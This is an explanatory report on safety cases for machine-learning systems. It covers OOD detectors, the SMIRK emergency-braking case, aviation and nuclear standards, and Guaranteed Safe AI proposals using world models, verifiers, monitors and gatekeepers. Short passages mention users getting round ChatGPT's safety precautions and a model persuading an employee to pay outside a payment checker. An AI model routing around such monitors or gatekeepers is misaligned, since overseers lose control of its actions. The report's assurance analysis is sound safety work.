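Once the balancing machine has a detector, its safety case still has to defend eight residual claims:

1. The certified property is the right one, so the machine does no unacceptable harm while it holds.
2. The measured input reflects the world.
3. The detector misses exits no more often than stated.
4. The alarm comes in time.
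5. The fallback is safe from every state in which an alarm can occur.
6. Common-cause failures of the network and detector are no more frequent than stated.
7. Exits occur no more often than assumed.
8. Updates do not invalidate any of these claims.

The engineers needed the claims about the property, the input and updates before they added a detector. The claim about exits is now weaker, because it used to be that none would occur. The claims about the detector, the alarm, the fallback and common causes are new.

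### What supports each claim and what would defeat it

Engineers support the claim about the property with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the machine could hurt somebody and checking that the property rules them out. The claim fails if the machine can injure somebody while the property holds. On the balancing machine, for example, the torque could stay below 6 newton-metres while the rod falls on somebody's hand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. A proof cannot close this gap, because it starts from the specification.

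Comparing a sensor's readings with those of a more accurate instrument can support the claim that they reflect the world. An undetected sensor fault, or software that mistakes Fahrenheit for Celsius, would make that claim false.

A proof can support the claim about missed exits if the region is a box. For a learned detector, engineers need to count misses on a large, representative set of exits. A single miss disproves a claim that the detector catches every exit, but not a claim that it misses one in 1,000. If that rate were correct, the chance of two or more misses in the first 100 exits would be only about 1 in 200, so two misses that early would be a good reason to reopen the case. Engineers can count misses in service only if they have another way to find them, such as a second sensor whose recordings they check afterwards.

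For the timing claim, engineers compare the longest delay between an exit and the fallback taking effect with the shortest time in which harm could follow. A single response slower than that longest delay could make the claim false.

The fallback claim is harder to support, because an alarm can occur in any state outside R. Engineers therefore need to know how far the machine can get before the fallback takes over. The balancing machine takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, and inside the box the rod turns at no more than 1 radian per second. If nothing hits the rod, it can be at most about 0.02 radians past the limit by the first reading outside the box. Suppose tests show that the brake is safe at any angle up to 1.0 radian. To get past that angle between two readings, the rod would have to turn half a radian in 20 milliseconds, which only a violent knock could cause. The safety case has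 to assume that no such knock occurs. This resembles the original assumption but allows a much larger region, so it is easier to defend.

If the fallback is a human driver, the claim also requires the driver to be paying attention.

To look for common causes of failure, engineers list everything the network and detector share, such as sensors, power supplies and training data. They can then disable each shared part in turn and check whether the alarm still works. They are unlikely to find every shared weakness, so it is better to claim a maximum rate for such failures, like M1 in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, than to claim there are none.

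An alarm log can support the claim about the exit rate if engineers work out which alarms were false and allow for missed exits. A new route, a worn part or a change of season could invalidate that claim. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, from slow ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. A weekly count of alarms may reveal a sudden change but miss a slow one.

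Engineers need a record of which safety claims depend on each part of the system, so that they know which tests to repeat after an update. A claim would fail if a change affected it and nobody noticed. New tyres, for example, can alter a vehicle's stopping distance without any change to its software.

### A worked argument for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries people between two buildings on a private road at up to 5 metres per second. Its sensors measure its speed, the slope of the road and the distance to the nearest object ahead. A network uses these readings to choose how hard to accelerate or brake. Engineers have proved that, at speeds up to 5 metres per second and on slopes up to 3 per cent, the network always brakes fully when an object is within the stopping distance plus 2 metres. The detector raises an alarm if the measured speed or slope exceeds its limit,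 and a separate brake then stops the shuttle.

The main claim is that the speed control causes at most 10 injuries per million hours on this road. The table divides that limit between the residual claims, using invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | Injuries per million hours, at most | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking within that distance is enough to prevent injury | Hazard analysis; records of human drivers on the same road | 2 | A child may run out from the side, too close for the shuttle to stop |
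| Readings are accurate, and faults that affect both the network and the detector are rare | Calibration; a separate speed sensor for the detector | 2 | Both still use the same slope sensor |
| Exits occur at most once in 1,000 hours, and the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Four exits in 10,000 hours of logs; a proof of the comparisons; tests of the compiled code | 1 | All the logs are from summer |
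| After a real exit, the brake fails to stop the shuttle in time on at most 1 occasion in 1,000 | Brake tests at higher speeds and on steeper slopes than the limits allow | 1 | Nobody has tested the brake on ice |
| False alarms occur at most once in 100 hours, and the brake injures somebody on at most 1 in 10,000 | Alarm logs; measurements of braking force | 1 | Frail passengers may fall during a sudden stop |
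| Nobody changes a part without repeating the tests that depend on it | Software version check at start-up; maintenance records | None set aside | A contractor may fit different tyres |

The total is 7 injuries per million hours, which leaves a margin of 3.

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes Rushby and Bloomfield's Assurance 2.0 method, in which doubts like those in the last column are called defeaters. A defeater can have its own argument and evidence, which refute or support it. For example, a winter of logs with few exits would refute the doubt about summer data, and a long skid in a test on ice would support the doubt about the brake.

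The doubt about summer data is especially important because the exit rate affects both missed exits and brake failures. The total would reach the shuttle's limit of 10 injuries per million hours if exits were 2.5 times as frequent as assumed, and it would rise to 25 if they became ten times as frequent in winter.

The operator could agree in advance to stop the service after six exits within 2,000 hours. At the assumed rate, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of 2,000-hour periods. If exits became ten times as frequent, the sixth would come after about 600 hours on average. But if they became 2.5 times as frequent, only about 38 per cent of such periods would contain six or more, so the shuttle could run at its limit for a long time before the rule stopped it.

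The argument depends on seven rates. If the engineers have 95 per cent confidence in each one, this guarantees only 65 per cent confidence that all seven are within their limits. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, they would need about 99.3 per cent for each. Some of the rates are also very hard to test. To show that the brake injures somebody on at most one false alarm in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 sudden stops with passengers and no injuries. They would have to rely instead on measurements of braking force and medical knowledge about falls.

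### A published case for emergency braking

A real safety case is much longer than this table. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car to avoid pedestrians. It follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence. SMIRK has no local certificate, so its safety case relies on tests.

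The intended conditions are very limited: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The system works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates how soon the car would hit it.
2. If the time is less than four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If the network finds one, an OOD detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
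4. If it does, and the object also passes some simple physical checks, the car brakes. If the detector raises an alarm, the car does not brake.

The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction triggers an alarm.

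Borg and colleagues added the detector to prevent "ghost braking" (braking for something that is not a pedestrian). They require the component to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data and that the network mistakes for pedestrians. This requirement sets no numerical limit, but a separate one limits false detections to 0.1 per 100 images within 80 metres.

A false alarm in SMIRK is an alarm on a real pedestrian, for whom the car then fails to brake. These are the results on images that the developers had not used:

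| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m (per cent of images) | 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m (per cent) | 1 or 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The network alone made too many false detections, and adding the detector brought them well below the limit. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but this depends on which limit applies to the five-image sequences. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, whereas the results tables use a limit of 3 per cent. With the detector, the system meets only the 3 per cent limit.

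The additional misses were also concentrated on one type of pedestrian. The three simulated people in the images are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. The training data had contained only three adults in casual or business clothes, so the detector probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. Each person appears in about the same number of images, so the system missed the construction worker in between 8 and 9 per cent of his images within 50 metres. This is above the 7 per cent limit, but that limit applies to all pedestrians together. The system is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately, as the group with the worst results overall, and found that the system missed them in only 0.81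 per cent of images within 50 metres.

An earlier test had not revealed this problem. It used a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual clothes, and adding the detector raised the number of missed pedestrians only from 173 to 193.

The safety case allows some misses because the driver can still brake. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judged that a missed pedestrian could easily be fatal but that the driver had a good chance of preventing the accident. Ghost braking could also be fatal, they judged, and the driver could do almost nothing about it. This is a reasonable argument for preferring misses to ghost braking, but it depends on the driver already watching the road, because a car at 70 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in about 2.6 seconds. Once the detector rejects an object, it also keeps treating that object as anomalous, so one mistake about a pedestrian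 can affect the rest of the encounter.

Borg and colleagues also keep a log of known weaknesses, which designers of other vehicle systems can use to plan a response. One of these weaknesses is that the detector itself could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

They then tested the whole system in the simulator. It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the construction worker, and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. The system had recognised her at the first opportunity, but the car didn't have time to stop. The system also braked in all 25 randomly varied versions of these scenarios. Even if all 50 were a random sample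 of real encounters, we could only be 95 per cent confident that the system fails to brake in no more than about 6 per cent of them.

The evidence about ghost braking is narrower because the only objects in the tests were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The system never braked for these shapes in these simulations, and on the unused images the detector rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of objects on a real road would be completely different.

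The detector also cannot check whether the car is still in its intended conditions. An early version examined the whole image and gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the basic shapes. The final version examines only the area around each suspected pedestrian the network finds. If fog hides a pedestrian from the network, the detector receives no image to check. The safety case therefore still relies on the assumption that the car operates in clear daylight.

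Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Because they published the safety case in such detail, others can find problems like the one with the construction worker.

### An unusual input is not always a dangerous one

The construction worker was unusual compared with the training data, but the car still needed to brake for him. Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "out of distribution" with "unsafe". A system can handle something unfamiliar safely, but the safety case cannot guarantee that it will, because its evidence applies only to the conditions the case was written for.

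They also point out that an alarm can have different causes. If a car built for Europe meets a Chinese road sign, it has left its intended conditions. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the network may not have learned it from the few examples in its training data. The first alarm suggests that the car is in the wrong place, and the second suggests that the developers need more data.

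Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who use a detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely a system will operate, because a system that works correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1 per cent. In SMIRK, the detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, making the component less accurate overall. Whether it made the car safer depends on how much harm each kind of error causes and how often the car encounters each kind of object. The test images cannot establish this, because 97 per cent of them contained pedestrians, a far higher proportion than a car would encounter on a country road.

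Hodge and colleagues still recommend a measurable requirement, namely a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers cannot test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". They also suggest including the frequency and accuracy of OOD detection among the criteria for releasing a system. These recommendations are consistent with their warnings as long as engineers treat the measurements as evidence for the claims about exits and misses, and defend the other residual claims separately.

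### Where the justification can stop

Somebody could ask for further evidence behind every piece of evidence in these cases. Safety engineers end the questioning with acceptance criteria, conditions they agree in advance to treat as sufficient. These criteria differ between industries.

ISO 21448 is a car industry standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, developers test the vehicle in known hazardous scenarios, then search for new ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter any that nobody has found. If the remaining risk is small enough, they record it as acceptable. Otherwise they change the design and repeat the process. The justification therefore depends on an estimate about unknown scenarios, which is often difficult to support.

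SMIRK's safety case rests on its performance limits and on one explicit assumption, that the earlier hazard analysis gave the component the right safety requirements. The team took its main accuracy threshold, 93 per cent, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in its own tests. It used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. Limits chosen this way give developers a clear target, but meeting them does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The shuttle example avoids this problem by deriving each limit from a maximum number of injuries, although somebody still has to decide how many injuries are acceptable.

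Aviation rules for machine learning are still changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) invited comments on a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI until 12 August 2026, with a consolidation phase to follow. In a 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. On this principle, a detector that is the last protection against a crash needs much stronger evidence than one that only advises a pilot, so the questioning can stop earlier for the advisory detector. The evidence EASA lists includes monitoring in operation and change management, which correspond to the residual claims about exit rates and updates.

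Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed aviation standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, lists the standard as still under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer cannot settle an argument about a detector by showing that the detector complies with it.

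The nuclear industry uses independence as a stopping point. Stroud reproduces slides from EDF Energy, a nuclear power station operator, that describe a justification with two "legs". The first is evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice, with additional measures to make up for any shortfalls. The second comes from people independent of the manufacturer, who might analyse the code or run statistical tests. Engineers cannot count the same work towards both legs. For an envelope detector, the developers might supply a proof and a separate team might test the compiled code with exits the developers had not seen. SMIRK's developers divided the work similarly, giving the final tests of the network to engineers from a company that had not helped develop it.

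In some British industries, the law sets the stopping point. Stroud traces the modern safety case to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop adding protection when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator could use this rule to defend an unproved detector, but only after considering whether a proof, a second sensor or a narrower set of operating conditions would be worth the cost.

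Assurance 2.0 requires what Rushby and Bloomfield call "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision to accept the system. Minor doubts can remain if they would not change that decision. The four comparisons on the balancing machine might meet this criterion, but a learned detector probably would not, because engineers could discover a new kind of missed exit at any time.

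An approval can also have an expiry date. Stroud's example is the annual roadworthiness test for British cars. One car passed in April 2026 with a nail in a tyre and a cracked lamp, both listed on its certificate as defects to monitor and repair if necessary. The certificate is valid until April 2027. An approval for the driverless shuttle could likewise list the open doubts about ice and the shared slope sensor, and lapse after a year, or sooner if six exits occur within 2,000 hours.

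## Does the answer change for general-purpose AI systems?

The detector on the balancing machine can be complete because two measured numbers determine whether a reading lies in the box. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that operates other software, takes in text, images and the outputs of the programs it uses. No short list of measurements determines which of these inputs it will handle acceptably, so it is unclear what could serve as the certified region.

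### Certificates that cover almost nothing

Certificates for networks that process text or images usually cover small changes to one particular input. Suppose engineers could prove that a language model's answer to a 100-word question keeps some property even if users replace any of 20 words with one of five synonyms. The certificate would cover 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions of the question. If each word is one token and the model knows 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of that length. Even a million such certificates would cover only questions almost identical to those the engineers had expected.

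An envelope detector for this region would be easy to prove complete, because it only compares each word with a list. But it would raise an alarm on nearly every real question, so it would be little better than a detector that always raises an alarm.

Engineers cannot produce even these certificates for the largest models. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, verification tools can handle networks of the size used for control and perception, but full verification of general-purpose models is still far from technically feasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a model with a few billion parameters is very small by today's standards but far larger than anything the tools can usefully verify. Steve Omohundro, a prominent defender of formal verification, agrees that directly proving properties of such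 networks is unlikely to be practical.

Engineers would also have to state the property to be proved. They can write a torque limit as a number, but they can't do that for "never gives harmful advice". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead require that the system never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

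### A guarantee that depends on a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design that does not require engineers to understand the network. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't. In a version that checks each output, the design works like this:

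1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. The verifier uses the world model to check the action against the specification.
3. The action takes effect only if it passes.
4. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows.
5. If they disagree, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

The unverified assumption is now in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and no proof can establish that it does. The monitor in step 4 is an envelope detector that checks whether the system is still in conditions where the world model is accurate. As with the balancing machine, the safety case therefore needs claims about exits the monitor misses and about the fallback.

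A footnote in the paper shows how much depends on this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37 per cent, even though the proof contains no mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the model's errors before they do harm, and the backup always works. The chance of an uncaught error at each step falls to 0.00005, and the guarantee rises to 95 per cent. For an open-ended system, however, it is hard to see how anyone could establish ε or the monitor's catch rate.

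Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. In the example without a monitor, running for 100 steps instead of 1,000 raises the guarantee from 37 to 90 per cent. But over ten such periods in a row, it falls back to 37 per cent unless the engineers learn enough between periods to correct the model.

The backup can have its own world model with weaker assumptions. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the full specification applies in a stated set of scenarios, and a smaller core of safety rules applies outside them. If the main model assumes dry roads and the backup's model allows wet ones, rain invalidates only the main model. This is a good way to end a chain of checks because each assumption is easier to defend than the last, but it works only if engineers can describe the wider set of conditions.

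### Whether the proposal only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds raises the objection this report examines in almost the same words: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough, and he would rather spend the effort asking what could go wrong and why. Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of rules, and that even with complete rules, engineers would struggle to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

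Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to the complaint that an assumption remains, since that complaint applies equally to ordinary testing. Writing the assumption down also helps in practice, because a monitor can check a stated assumption such as "the road is dry" but not an unstated one, though writing it down does not show that it is likely to be true.

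They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but people can't audit a world model that is implicit in a network's weights, and a verifier can't use it.

Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the paper, gives a more specific reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it never rules out something that can happen. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature. For the balancing machine, engineers could allow for every push up to a certain strength without predicting who will bump the bench.

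This is the conservative reply again, and it has the same drawback. The more possibilities the model allows, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. Engineers could let the model's humans respond to a message in any way, but then almost no message would be provably safe, since some possible reader might respond by doing harm. If they narrow the range, they need evidence that real people's responses fall within it.

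Another commenter's objection, that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, is much weaker. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, so it makes sense to check the model during operation. The comment does show that the word "guaranteed" can mislead readers who overlook that condition.

### A list of permitted DNA sequences

The dispute is clearest in an example about DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, which he reads as requiring proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He says such proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

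Omohundro replies in a comment on Ammann's post that they had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the machine would refuse anything else. Checking whether a sequence is on a list requires no biology, so engineers could prove that the gatekeeper's code never passes an unlisted one. The board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe would remain unproved, and researchers would have to wait for the board to approve a useful new sequence.

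The reply works for the list, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, also describes a more ambitious version. In that version, an AI agent verifies that a sequence's risk stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger against that version.

Omohundro's gatekeepers can also handle problems with too many acceptable answers to list. The AI system must supply a proof that its answer meets a formal specification, and the gatekeeper checks that proof. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check one. The gatekeeper therefore probably has a small probability of imperfection, however large the AI system is. Checking the proof does not establish whether the specification rules out the harm.

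### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a British government programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann directs it now. Its funding is £59 million, according to its web page. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

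Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

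ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress rather than a failure of the method, so they don't settle the dispute, but they move the work towards problems where the regress argument is easier to answer. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A message's bits determine whether it meets a firewall's rules, but there is no equally definite way to tell whether a person will follow bad advice.

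Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. Her thesis includes run-time checks of the world model as an additional layer of defence. She and the critics therefore agree on where the unproved part lies, and disagree mainly about how often people can make it small enough to audit.

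### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Safe AI means making the model itself trustworthy, which they consider intractable for opaque models. Safe use of AI means treating the model as an untrusted component and building a system around it that prevents harm when the model is wrong.

They observe that developers train language models to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but that this training is bound to be imperfect because the models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. To see why rare defects are so hard to remove, suppose a model has 100,000 defects, each affecting a different one in ten million prompts, so that it fails on 1 per cent of prompts overall. If developers test a million prompts and repair every defect they find, they will repair only about a tenth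 of the defects, and the model will still fail on about 0.9 per cent of prompts.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general-purpose AI systems need external checks, but acknowledge that the checks will often need AI too. Conventional software can check some answers, such as whether a timetable has any clashes. But for much of the work people do at a computer, it is hard even to specify what a correct result would be. They therefore call for AI-based checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable.

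That is a sensible aim, but it is hard to show that it has been met, because two models trained on much the same text may misunderstand the same request. Some harms also involve no error. A model may correctly answer a question from somebody planning an attack, and a detector for unusual inputs or wrong answers may then find nothing.

### Monitors that depend on a translation

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes translating what a network perceives into explicit objects and relations, which conventional software can check. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) A drone about to land might turn its camera image into a list of people and their positions. A monitor can then apply the rule "do not land within 5 metres of a person", and engineers can prove that it applies the rule correctly to every list.

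Like the car's distance check, this monitor fails if the network misses a person. The agenda calls this the neural-symbolic-physical gap and describes two other ways it can cause errors. The translation may record an uncertain relation as definite, or turn a correct decision into the wrong physical coordinates.

The agenda proposes to fix this by attaching information to each item on the list about how the network arrived at it, how uncertain it is and in what conditions it is valid. The drone could then avoid landing when an item is marked "possibly a person". This would catch some errors, but if the network missed a person entirely, there would be no item to attach a warning to. The safety case would still need tests of how often the network misses people in this way.

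For the near term, the agenda recommends tasks whose results software can check independently, such as translating code or verifying small components that guard a larger model. It leaves direct verification of general-purpose models until last.

### Limits on actions and judgements of meaning

Suppose a company uses a language model to handle its invoices. A separate program allows a payment only if it is at most £500, goes to an approved account and keeps the day's total within £2,000. Otherwise an employee decides. The program checks the proposed payment, not the text that led to it, so it doesn't need a certified region of inputs.

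Most of the earlier replies work here. The program is short, and engineers can prove that it enforces all three limits. The proof has to cover payments that arrive at the same time, since two could each pass before the program updates the total. The company can set the limits cautiously, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an employee's time. A new version of the model does not invalidate the proof.

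The company also has to show that every payment goes through the program, because the model might write an email that persuades an employee to pay by another route. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that a user can ask an AI tool that only gives advice for the best next action as a robot command, then run the commands in a loop.

Suppose the company adds the rule "pay only for work that somebody has done". An approved supplier could invoice £480 for an imaginary repair, and the payment would pass all three limits. A second model could look for suspicious invoices, but that requires a judgement about meaning, and hardly any of the replies apply to such a check. Engineers have no formula to prove the second model against, and it is no simpler than the model it checks. Making it more cautious sends more genuine invoices to the employee without showing how many false ones still pass. Engineers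 can test it, but dishonest suppliers can change their methods afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

The company may still accept the second model, because the payment limits cap the loss at £2,000 a day however many false invoices it misses. The harm from a chatbot that gives medical advice has no comparable cap. If the chatbot had to enter the drug and the amount in a form, conventional software could compare each dose with a table. But wrong advice to stop treatment may contain no number to check.
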